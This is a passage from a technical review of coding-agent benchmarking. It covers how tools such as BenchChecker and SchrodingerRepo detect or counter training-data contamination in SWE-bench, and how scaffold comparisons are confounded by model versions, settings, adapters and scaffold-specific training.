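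Licensed company code removes that familiarity at an even higher cost per task. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests eight combinations of model and scaffold on private production code, but has only ten tasks. A developer who wants to test a new scaffold on someone else's private tasks also needs the owner to run the scaffold. The alternative is to build a private set, as *Harness or Model?* did with its 80 tasks. Whenever an agent runs on a hosted model, the model's vendor still receives the text of the private task, so the owner has to make sure the vendor will not train on it.

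## Filtering or rewriting familiar tasks

A team that cannot get enough unseen tasks can try to make an old benchmark informative again by filtering or rewriting its tasks. SWE-bench Verified already has working environments and years of published scores, so reusing it saves much of the work of creating new tasks. The team can filter out the tasks a model has probably seen and rescore the rest, or keep every task and rewrite the names, wording or layout that the model might recognise.

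### How BenchChecker finds contaminated tasks

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its filtering on how model developers collect training code. They usually take a recent snapshot of each project, because older code would teach the model outdated functions. The snapshot contains any earlier fix that nobody has removed. BenchChecker therefore treats a task as contaminated if the model trained on the repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff.

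To test for the repository, BenchChecker gives the model the beginning of a code snippet and checks whether any of its many sampled continuations contains the exact next word. A correct answer counts as a hit. The snippets have to meet three conditions, so that a hit is hard to explain without training on the project:

- The snippet occurs more than once in the repository, which makes the model more likely to have memorised it.
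- The missing word is rare in other repositories.
- The beginning of the snippet gives little clue to the missing word.

Under these conditions, the test made no errors with StarCoder-15B, an open code model, on the SWE-bench Verified repositories and a control group. When Wu and colleagues allowed common words as targets, the test wrongly flagged 49% of the control repositories.

A binomial test then compares the hits with the number expected from guessing. If the model has never seen the repository, each query has a small base rate P₀ of producing a hit. The probability of at least *k* hits in *n* queries is:

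p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

With 20 queries and a base rate of 0.1, a model that has not seen the repository should get about two hits. The probability of it getting six or more is about 0.011, so six hits would be good evidence that the repository was in the training data. Four hits would not be, because the probability of four or more is 0.13. These figures assume that the queries are independent, but snippets from one project often resemble each other, so the true probabilities may be higher. BenchChecker removes near-duplicates to limit this. It also gives more weight to hits on rare, unpredictable words, so its actual calculation is more complicated than this example.

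The test for the fix uses no information about the model except its cutoff date. BenchChecker finds the part of the snapshot that corresponds to the gold patch and measures how similar the two are. One Astropy fix, for example, replaces the value `1` with the variable `right` in a single line. The corrected line is still in the later snapshot, so the task counts as contaminated. If the code has changed too much for a clear match, BenchChecker puts the snapshot's version into the old program and runs the task's tests. A pass means the snapshot contains an equivalent fix.

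### How accurate it is

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on three open models that they describe as trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code, so they could look up which fixes it contains. For StarCoder2-15B on SWE-bench Verified, BenchChecker caught 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the clean ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random contaminated task above a random clean one, was around 0.9 across six benchmarks. Four older methods, which need the probabilities a model assigns to each word, mostly scored close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. BenchChecker did worst on two sets of Java bugs, where it missed 20 to 25% of the contaminated tasks.

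These are good results for detecting contamination, but they do not measure memorisation. The repository test also had an easy control group, because 100 of the unseen Python projects were created after the training cutoff. Separating them from Django is easier than finding out whether a vendor left a particular popular project out of its training data.

For every closed model, the repository test flagged every repository in both benchmarks that Wu and colleagues examined, so it filtered out nothing. In practice, a task therefore stayed in the filtered set only if its fix was missing from the snapshot at the cutoff.

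Passing this filter is a weak guarantee that a task is clean. Most of the fixes are from before 2023, and nearly all the leading models have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. The fix for a typical remaining task was public for some time before the maintainers rewrote or removed the code. An earlier snapshot, a copy of the project or a copy of SWE-bench itself could still have put the fix in the training data. Wu and colleagues found few such cases in The Stack v2 (3.2% for Verified), but a vendor may have trained on full commit histories. For such models, they recommend dropping every task from a detected repository, which would leave no tasks in Verified.

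### Do scaffolds with the same model lose equally?

Wu and colleagues rescored the ten best submissions on each of two leaderboards and reported each drop in resolve rate as a share of the original rate. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 352 of the 500 Verified tasks (70.4%) and 108 of the 174 that remained after filtering (62.1%). This 8.3-point fall is a relative drop of 11.8%, the largest among the ten Verified submissions.

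On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark, the largest relative drop in success rate was 55.9%. It came from SWE-agent with Llama 4, which went from solving 20 of 128 tasks to solving 4 of 58. Two more successes among the 58 would have reduced the drop to 34%, so the 55.9% figure is very uncertain.

Scaffolds using the same model had similar relative drops, which differed by at most 3.3 percentage points on Multi-SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination affects different scaffolds consistently.

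Even if they are right, the scaffold gain can change. Suppose two scaffolds score 60% and 50%, and both lose a fifth of their score after filtering. They then score 48% and 40%, so the gain shrinks from 10 points to 8. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-agent led Agentless by 7.0 points on the full set and 5.2 points on the filtered one, although their relative drops were nearly identical (28.4% and 29.1%).

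The evidence for equal drops is also weak. The top ten on Multi-SWE-bench include only three pairs of scaffolds that share a model. The difference of 3.3 points comes from the pair using OpenAI's o1, where SWE-agent resolved 14 of the 71 remaining tasks and Agentless resolved 13. One more success would have cut Agentless's relative drop from 13.2% to 6.5%, so the close agreement is partly luck.

The Verified leaderboard allows a better comparison, because six of the top ten submissions list Claude 4 Sonnet as their model. The resolve rates below follow from the counts that Wu and colleagues report:

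| Scaffold | All 500 tasks | 174 kept tasks | 326 removed tasks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM | 76.8% | 70.1% | 80.4% | 8.7% |
| Lingxi | 74.6% | 69.0% | 77.6% | 7.6% |
| Refact | 74.4% | 69.0% | 77.3% | 7.3% |
| Tools | 72.4% | 65.5% | 76.1% | 9.5% |
| Moatless | 70.8% | 64.4% | 74.2% | 9.1% |
| OpenHands | 70.4% | 62.1% | 74.8% | 11.8% |

If memorisation had inflated the scaffold gains, the gaps between scaffolds should be larger on the removed tasks than on the kept ones, but they are not consistently larger. EPAM leads OpenHands by 5.5 points on the removed tasks and 8.0 on the kept ones, while it leads Moatless by 6.1 on the removed tasks and 5.7 on the kept ones. On 174 tasks, a difference of 2.5 points is only about four tasks. Different teams submitted these results and may have used different settings or extra models, so the gaps may not be due to the scaffolds alone.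 If the model has also seen many of the kept tasks, the gaps should be similar in both groups whatever the effect of memorisation.

Another finding suggests how a scaffold could increase the use of memory. All ten leading submissions failed on the same 30 tasks whose fixes BenchChecker flagged as seen. In 16 of these, the agent edited the wrong part of the code, and in eight it fixed only part of the bug. One Django task needed a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone, but TRAE with Doubao-Seed changed a different function in the PostgreSQL code. Wu and colleagues argue that a model cannot apply a memorised fix if it is looking in the wrong place. If so, a better search tool could help the model use the memorised fix, which would inflate the measured gain. But the model may not have remembered these fixes, and the failures alone don't show which explanation is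 right.

### Are the remaining tasks equally hard?

The kept tasks are harder than the full set, so the relative drops do not measure contamination reliably. In the set kept for Claude 4 Sonnet, annotators expected 14.4% of tasks to take one to four hours, compared with 8.4% in the full set. They expected 33% to take less than 15 minutes, compared with 39% in the full set.

Giving each difficulty group its original weight corrects part of this. The drop for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet then shrinks from 8.3 points to 5.3, and the drop for TRAE with Doubao-Seed, the top submission, shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.2. On the tasks expected to take 15 minutes to an hour, which make up just over half of the benchmark, no submission in the top ten had a relative drop of more than 3.4%, and two improved.

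The correction is incomplete because tasks in the same time group can still differ. The filter keeps fixes that the maintainers later removed or rewrote, and this code may be more complicated than code that has stayed unchanged.

Differences in task difficulty also weaken the claim that models rely on memory more for harder bugs. That claim is based mainly on the one-to-four-hour tasks, where the relative drops were at least 20% for all ten submissions. But there are only 42 such tasks, and the filter removed 17 of them for most submissions. If those 17 are easier than the other 25, every submission will show a drop. The agreement among ten submissions is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be.

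Wu and colleagues also report that the relative drop shrank from about 40% for a model released in 2023 to 5% for one released in 2025, and they take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. The trend is less clear than these two figures make it look, because GPT-4 is the only 2023 model and the 5% is for Doubao-Seed, which had the smallest drop. The other 2025 models on the list lost between 8.7% and 14.7%.

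Relative drops also tend to shrink as scores rise. GPT-4 fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, a loss of 9.5 points and a relative drop of 42.5%. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, fell from 68.2% to 58.9%, a similar loss of 9.3 points but a relative drop of 13.7%. Each model also has its own filtered set, from 128 to 174 tasks, because the cutoffs differ. Newer models probably solve more unfamiliar tasks, but these results do not show that they have memorised less.

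### Screening out patches that look memorised

Some vendors filter by looking at what their models submitted. Anthropic writes in a footnote to its 2026 model announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that its memorisation screens flag some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. It reports that the improvement over Opus 4.6 "holds" when it excludes every problem with signs of memorisation. It does not give the filtered scores or the number of flagged problems, so readers can't tell whether the lead stayed the same or shrank a little.

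Anthropic was more open about its filtering for Claude Mythos Preview. Besides its model-based auditor, it used a simple rule that flags comments copied word for word from the gold patch. It also published scores at every auditor threshold, so the conclusion does not depend on one arbitrary setting.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran a similar screen on the refactoring and test-writing tasks of SWE Atlas and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions.

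Unlike BenchChecker, screening submitted patches can bias a scaffold comparison. A patch that closely matches the gold patch will usually pass the tests, so the screen mostly removes tasks that some agent resolved. Suppose a new scaffold resolves 40 tasks that the old one missed and misses 25 that the old one resolved, a gain of 3 points on 500 tasks. The screen flags 10 of the 40 and 2 of the 25. On the remaining 488 tasks, the gain is 7 tasks, or 1.4 points. If the model had memorised those fixes, the lower figure is fairer. If the new scaffold led the model to the same short fix the maintainers wrote, the screen has removed part of a real gain.

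Wu and colleagues rejected patch comparison for related reasons. A model can work out a patch that resembles the gold patch, or remember the logic of a fix but write it differently. BenchChecker chooses tasks regardless of whether an agent resolved them, which makes it the fairer filter for comparing scaffolds, but it removes about two thirds of Verified and may still leave many exposed tasks.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a repository

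Rewriting avoids the loss of tasks. SchrodingerRepo is the tool that Chen and colleagues built after their experiment with gradually revealed issues. It changes how a task looks to the agent but keeps the same bug and the same tests. The changes have four levels:

- Level 1 rewrites the issue text. One language model paraphrases and reorders it, and another checks that no requirement has been lost.
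- Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes, functions and variables. It splits each name into words and replaces them consistently. In Django, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. The names of Python's built-in functions and outside libraries stay the same.
- Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file. It first works out which definitions depend on others, so that the program still loads.
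- Level 4 has an agent rewrite the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

At Level 2, a translator sits between the agent and the repository. It replaces the original names in everything the agent reads and restores them in the agent's commands, so the files on disk stay unchanged. Levels 3 and 4 change the files themselves, but only those that the gold patch modifies, because rewriting whole projects would cost too much.

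Chen and colleagues ran each project's tests on the level 3 and level 4 versions. They kept a version only if the tests that passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. The second condition excludes rewrites that fixed the bug by accident. For each level, reviewers also checked whether the original and new versions of 100 random tasks described the same problem and gave equivalent information. These checks are sensible, but the tests only cover behaviour that someone thought to test.

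All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, and Chen and colleagues averaged the results over three differently disguised versions of each task. The resolve rates on Verified were:

| Version of the tasks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Level 1: issue text | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Level 2: names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Level 3: order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
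| Level 4: local code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

With all four levels, the drop was 8.4 points for GPT-5.1, 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.0 for DeepSeek. Renaming alone accounts for the whole drop for DeepSeek and most of it for the other two. A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, dropped the most, by 14.4 points (from 56.7% to 42.3%), but it ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result is not comparable with the others. Running it on the other 200 tasks as well would have helped test whether the drop is larger where the model remembers more.

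The agents also did much more work on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions and read more than three times as much text. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the code, and the rest were for editing and testing. In one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch both times, but it needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones. In the original version, it searched for a familiar method name and found the right file at once.

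### Does the disguise remove memory or add difficulty?

Chen and colleagues attribute the drops to the loss of familiar cues. Alternatively, the disguised tasks may be harder for everyone. Good names help a programmer who has never seen the project, and `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database results. The translator may also make mistakes. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100 actions, so some runs may have reached the 250-action limit.

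To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from the March 2026 set of SWE-rebench, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. If disguising tasks made them harder, the resolve rate should fall on these too. It stayed at 17.27%, or 19 of the 110 tasks.

This is the right kind of control, but the unchanged resolve rate is weak evidence because it comes from only one model, which failed most of the new tasks in their original form. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks after they were disguised. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would have been four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a change of that size.

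The agent's effort is better evidence, since it can rise even when few tasks change outcome. Disguising the new tasks made GPT-5.4-mini take 8% more actions and read 22% more text, compared with 76% and 255% more on Verified. So the disguise makes unseen tasks somewhat harder, but most of the extra effort on Verified seems to come from losing something familiar. The two sets are not perfectly comparable, because an agent that fails a task early may not show the full increase in effort.

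The control cannot show whether the model lost its memory of particular fixes or its general knowledge of the project, because the new tasks come from a different mix of repositories. Chen and colleagues noticed larger cost increases in old, widely used projects, which points towards knowledge of the project. So does a smaller experiment with questions about three repositories, where there was no fix to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's average score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mainly because of the renaming, while DeepSeek's fell by only about half a point. Disguising new issues from the twelve SWE-bench repositories would separate the two kinds of knowledge better.

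The drops may also understate how much the models have memorised. SchrodingerRepo replaces names that might trigger recall, but the bug and its fix stay the same. A model that recognises Django despite the new names can still use memorised information about the fix.

### Other ways to change a benchmark

The level 1 results suggest that rewriting only the issue text does little to counter memorisation. Two models scored the same as before, and DeepSeek lost 2.0 points. With a paraphrased issue, the agent still works in a repository full of familiar names.

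Chen and colleagues cite work that changes benchmarks for other purposes. *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg and colleagues alters tasks to make the evaluation more realistic, and *RepoMirage* changes the structure of the repositories. A lower score on a more realistic request does not measure memorisation, because the request may leave out useful information. Chen and colleagues also point out that a modified benchmark can end up in training data once published. SchrodingerRepo can produce a new version for every run by changing a random seed.

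A rewrite can also change the correct answer. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Kong and colleagues that heavily altered the code in Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, and checked whether models still produced the original patch. If the original patch no longer fits the code, a model that writes it anyway is probably recalling it. Anthropic similarly changed 100 questions about charts, for example by asking for the second-lowest series instead of the second-highest. All three models tested scored higher on the new questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorised answers had helped them little. Changing a software bug takes more work, because someone has to write a new fix and new tests.

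### Using rewritten tasks to compare scaffolds

Chen and colleagues used only one scaffold, so their results do not show how the disguise affects a scaffold gain. A team could measure this by running two scaffolds with the same backbone on the original and disguised tasks and comparing the gain on each set. A scaffold with better search tools might well gain more on the disguised tasks, because agents spend most of their extra effort on those tasks finding the relevant code. The evidence for this is mixed. Of the three models that ran on all of Verified, DeepSeek took the most actions on the original tasks and lost the fewest points. But Gemini took slightly more actions than DeepSeek on its 300 original tasks and lost the most points.

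The disguise has to work equally well for both scaffolds. SchrodingerRepo's translator handles shell commands, which is enough for mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold that indexes the code or uses an editor's navigation tools may read the files directly and show the model the original names. The model would then have familiar cues with that scaffold but not with the other, and an advantage that came from its memory would be attributed to the scaffold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such tools need extra adaptation. Before trusting the result, a team should search both scaffolds' logs for original names such as `QuerySet`.

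## Comparing scaffolds on the same model

Even with clean tasks and a closed environment, a score can rise because the model changed, and the public SWE-bench leaderboards seldom keep the model fixed.

### Why leaderboards cannot show a scaffold gain

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined every entry on the Lite and Verified leaderboards up to July 2025. SWE-bench did not require submitters to explain how they got their results, so the researchers searched papers, blog posts and LinkedIn for details. They still could not identify the model behind 18 of the 99 Verified entries. Some of the others combine several models, including the top entry, ByteDance's TRAE, which scored 75.2% with three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

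The leading entry on Verified also tended to change when new models came out. Until January 2025, the leading entries used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or an undisclosed model. An entry with OpenAI's o1 then took the lead, followed by one that combined o1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From May, every leading entry included a Claude 4 model. Martinez and Franch found no scaffold design that was consistently best. Teams were changing their scaffolds during the same months, so it isn't possible to tell from the leaderboard how much of the rise came from the models.

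Entries that list the same model are only slightly more informative. Seven Verified entries list GPT-4o alone, with a median score of 27% and a best score of 38.8%. Scaffolds may not explain all of that gap of almost 12 points, because the teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o or different numbers of attempts. Eleven entries list the open model Qwen2.5, but several of those teams had trained it further, so they were not running the same model.

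An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Two scaffolds, A and B, each run on an old and a new model:

| | Old model | New model | Model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Scaffold B | 42% | 63% | 21 points |
| Scaffold gain | 2 points | 3 points | |

Suppose a leaderboard lists only A with the old model and B with the new one. The contrast is 23 points, and there are two correct ways to split it:

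63 − 40 = (42 − 40) + (63 − 42) = 2 + 21

63 − 40 = (63 − 60) + (60 − 40) = 3 + 20

Either way, the scaffold accounts for only 2 or 3 of the 23 points. The two answers differ because B's advantage is one point larger on the new model, which statisticians call an interaction between model and scaffold. If the leaderboard instead listed A with the new model and B with the old one, B would score 18 points lower than A despite being the better scaffold.

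The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends either running every model in one specified scaffold or testing every combination of model and scaffold. A scaffold developer needs to fill in at least one column of the table above, and both columns to find out whether the gain carries over to another model.

### What has to match besides the model's name

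Two runs of the same model can differ in ways that affect the score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* documents many such differences among Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Most of the examples below come from its runs on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each task is worth 2.2 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the smaller effects.

- Exact version: DeepSeek retired its V4-Flash model, and the same API name now leads to V4.1-Flash. OpenCode resolved 19 of the 45 tasks with the old model and 27 with the new one. A team that tested its old scaffold before the switch and its new scaffold afterwards could have mistaken that rise for a scaffold gain.
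- Reasoning effort: With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mini-SWE-agent led Claude Code by 8 points when the model reasoned before answering, and trailed it by 6 when the researchers turned reasoning off. Scaffolds often set this by default. A year-old release of Claude Code, for example, leaves extended reasoning off.
- Output cap: This limits the length of a single response, including the model's reasoning. When a response reaches the cap, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not.
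- Context window: The same model may have a smaller window on one server than on another. This matters most for mini-SWE-agent, which stops when the window fills. With Qwen3.8-27B, it lost 11 of the 45 tasks this way, though the other scaffolds resolved only 3 of those 11.
- Time and step limits: With Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code had 36,000 seconds per task and OpenCode had 5,760. Giving OpenCode the longer limit removed all its time-outs but raised its successes only from 31 to 32 of 89 attempts. Step limits are harder to match because scaffolds count steps differently, and a sub-agent's steps may not count at all.
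- Network access: Blocking the network can break a scaffold. OpenCode downloads its search program at first use. Without that program, it scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B than when the researchers installed it in advance.
- Route to the model: Claude Code reaches other vendors' models through a translation layer, which might put it at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which all three scaffolds can call directly. Claude Code still did no better than the others on the 45 tasks.
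- Adapter: The code that connects each scaffold to the benchmark has to present the task and collect the patch in the same way.

How a scaffold handles a response that is cut short is part of its design, so a comparison should leave it unchanged, but users can usually change the size of the cap. When it is unclear whether a behaviour is part of the design or a user setting, a team can test the scaffolds both as shipped and with equal settings. If the gain disappears with equal settings, users of the old scaffold can probably get the same benefit by changing an option.

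### How an adapter moved a score from 19% to 73%

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Claw-SWE-Bench* how much the adapter can matter. They wanted to test general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, which people also use for tasks like web browsing. SWE-bench grades a patch, but OpenClaw normally finishes with a message to its user.

The minimal adapter gave OpenClaw the issue and had it write the patch as text in its final answer. A patch must give line numbers and surrounding code exactly, and even a missing line break at the end can make it unusable. Using GLM 5.1, OpenClaw resolved 19.1% of 350 tasks this way. The full adapter let OpenClaw edit the files directly, then generated the patch from the changes. With this adapter, the same model and scaffold resolved 73.4%.

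Three later runs with each adapter averaged 19.3% and 71.2%, so luck does not explain the difference. With the full adapter, fewer than 1.5% of the patches failed to apply.

The full adapter also uses a more detailed prompt, removes later commits from the repository and strips stray files from the patch, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. Removing later commits is very unlikely to have helped, since the agent could otherwise have found the fix in them.

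Publishing the share of empty or unusable patches for each scaffold makes a poor adapter easy to spot. In their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues use the same task prompt, one-hour time limit and method of collecting patches for every scaffold. Each scaffold keeps its own system prompt, tools and memory, because the comparison is meant to test those.

### Comparisons that found small differences

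In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which covers command-line work such as building software and recovering data. They ran each combination once.

| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
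| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Scaffolds on the same model differ by 0 to 8 points. The largest difference is only four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a large scaffold effect. The paper reports a 38% pass rate for Goose with MiniMax, which implies 19 successes, but its breakdown of failures gives 17, which would make the largest difference 10 points. The three scaffolds also shared most of their system prompt, which removed one of the ways they normally differ.

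The paper's headline result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This ratio is probably far too high. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent sends roughly 830 tokens of fixed instructions alone with every request, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Scaffolds also normally resend the conversation at each turn, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of what it sent. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports its tokens differently but consider the ratio robust.

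Turn limits also differed. Goose and OpenHands were limited to 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit, only the 15-minute time limit that applied to all three. OpenCode exceeded 40 turns in 12% of its recorded attempts with Qwen and 29% with MiniMax.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* is a stronger test because it uses more tasks and repeats many of the runs. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest Verified tasks in all three scaffolds, and four of them also attempted the larger set of 447. The resolve rates for those four were:

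| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, larger set (first runs) | 69.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, larger set | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, larger set (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks | 52.2% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

The larger set has twelve comparisons, each between two scaffolds on the same model. In eight of them, the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero, which is stronger evidence of similar performance than a small measured difference alone. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with each request.

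The other four comparisons all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. The largest gaps are with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode trails by 8 to 9 points, and the output cap is a likely cause. The cap ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code reached its cap in 52 attempts but nearly always got the model to continue. With a higher cap on the affected tasks, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. Chance could explain that rise, so the cause remains unproven.

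With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the effect reversed. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, but by less than 2 on the larger set. Across the seven models on the hardest tasks, each scaffold came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the seventh.

Two features of the test may have made the scaffolds look more alike than they are. First, Claude Opus 5.5 had little room to improve on Verified. It resolved 358 of the 391 tasks in all three scaffolds and failed 15 in all three, so the scaffolds' results differed on only 18. Second, the models have probably seen most of the fixes in training, and if they recall those fixes equally well in every scaffold, the gaps between scaffolds shrink.

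The researchers also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis questions, where remembered GitHub fixes would not help. On the spreadsheet tasks, the intervals exclude a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On the data-analysis questions, the measured differences were 1 point or less, but the intervals reach about 5 points. Memory of the fixes is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the scaffolds scored so similarly, at least with this model.

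### Studies that found large differences

Epoch AI takes the view that scaffolds matter as much as models, and several studies from 2026 report gaps large enough to support it.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six scaffolds with eight models on 106 tasks. Averaged over the models, the best scaffold (NanoBot) scored 76.2 and the worst (OpenClaw) scored 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points. Each run's score is its task-completion score multiplied by another language model's rating of how well the agent worked, so these are not resolve rates. On completion alone, the gap was still 21.6 points. Only 22 of the 106 tasks involved software engineering, so the result is weak evidence of how much scaffolds matter for fixing GitHub issues.

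A later version of the study has 300 tasks, ten models and seven scaffolds, and no longer scores the agent's way of working. On the 274 tasks that need only text, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5 to 10 points for eight of the ten models. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. A scaffold that works well with most models can therefore fail badly with another. These runs cast further doubt on the 40-fold token ratio, because OpenCode never used more than four times as many tokens per task as Goose.

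Zheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence about coding, since their 350 tasks are GitHub issues in eight programming languages. In the first version of their study, the best and worst of five scaffolds differed by 12.5 points with GLM 5.1 and 27.4 points with Qwen 3.6-flash. Each scaffold-model combination ran once, but the gap with Qwen 3.6-flash was still 24.3 points in a later version with seven scaffolds and three runs per combination. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scores ranged from 71.5% for GenericAgent to 81.7% for Hermes Agent.

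Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models, so one scaffold can lead consistently, at least within a small group. But its lead was sometimes narrow, such as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, where it was only about 2 points ahead of OpenClaw and nanobot.

These results are compatible with the small differences in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, because the two studies compared different kinds of scaffold. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are established coding agents, while most of those in *Claw-SWE-Bench* are general assistants that needed an adapter. *Claw-SWE-Bench* also gave every scaffold the same one-hour limit, which may have affected some more than others. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek's own scaffold averaged 1,577 seconds per task and Hermes Agent averaged 492, so DeepSeek's scaffold was more likely to reach the limit.

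A span also tends to grow as researchers add scaffolds, because it depends only on the best and worst scores. The same is true of models, so whether models or scaffolds appear to matter more depends largely on which systems a study includes. In the first version of *Claw-SWE-Bench*, changing the model moved the score by up to 29.4 points, about as much as changing the scaffold. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a span of 16.8 points across twelve models but only 4.9 across five scaffolds. Epoch AI's view holds only for some sets of systems.

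Leaderboards provide weaker evidence that scaffolds have large effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. The 15.7-point gap suggests a scaffold effect, but the comparison did not control for other settings.

### When a model has trained on one scaffold

A comparison can match every setting and still favour one scaffold because the model was trained on transcripts of agents using it. Developers often fine-tune models on agent transcripts, from which a model can learn a particular scaffold's tool names, editing format and usual order of steps, as well as how to fix bugs.

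Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, note that developers of open models collect these transcripts almost entirely in one scaffold, OpenHands. According to the summary of the study in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, models trained on them lost up to 29 points when they moved to another scaffold, while models without this training varied far less.

A loss of that size can reverse a result. Suppose a new scaffold would raise an ordinary model's score by 4 points. A developer tests it on a model that trained on the old scaffold's transcripts, and the unfamiliar tools lower its score by 10 points. The developer therefore measures a 6-point drop instead of a 4-point gain. If the model had trained on the new scaffold's transcripts instead, its familiarity with the tools would inflate the measured gain.

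Yao and colleagues describe a failure that may come from learned habits, though they did not examine the model's training data. In 261 attempts they inspected, Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, spread across 33 tasks. Of these calls, 68 were for `read` or `read_file`. In Goose, the model is supposed to read text files through the shell. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, and the model made no such errors there. The errors affected too few tasks to account for the whole 39-point gap.

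Thangarajah and colleagues think the most important of these habits concern planning. Some scaffolds make the agent write a plan before it starts, while others shape its work through the structure of the loop. The researchers built a layer that passes requests between any command-line scaffold and any model without changing the scaffold. Replacing the source of the plan improved performance by more than switching scaffolds reduced it. A model fine-tuned on a small set of transcripts with good planning, all from one scaffold, also improved in scaffolds it had not trained on.

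Vendors of closed models seldom disclose which scaffolds they train with, but each may favour its own. The evidence is mixed. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of the tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1, from another vendor, passed 78 to 79% in all four scaffolds tested. These results are consistent with Claude having an advantage in Anthropic's own scaffold. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Anthropic did not build, also did best in Claude Code.

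Other results show little or no home advantage:

- Claude Opus 5.5 led by about 2 points in Claude Code on the larger set in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and did not lead on the hardest tasks.
- DeepSeek's own scaffold scored 76.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, 5 points below Hermes Agent.
- On the 274 text-only tasks in the later version of *Harness-Bench*, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models did worse in Codex than in at least four of the other six scaffolds. On the other 26 tasks, however, Codex came first with two of the models and second with the third.

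A developer who suspects that a scaffold does better because the model's vendor built it can run both scaffolds on a model from a vendor that built neither. If the gain shrinks sharply, the original model's training is a likely reason, though the new model could also differ in other ways.

### Which models a gain applies to

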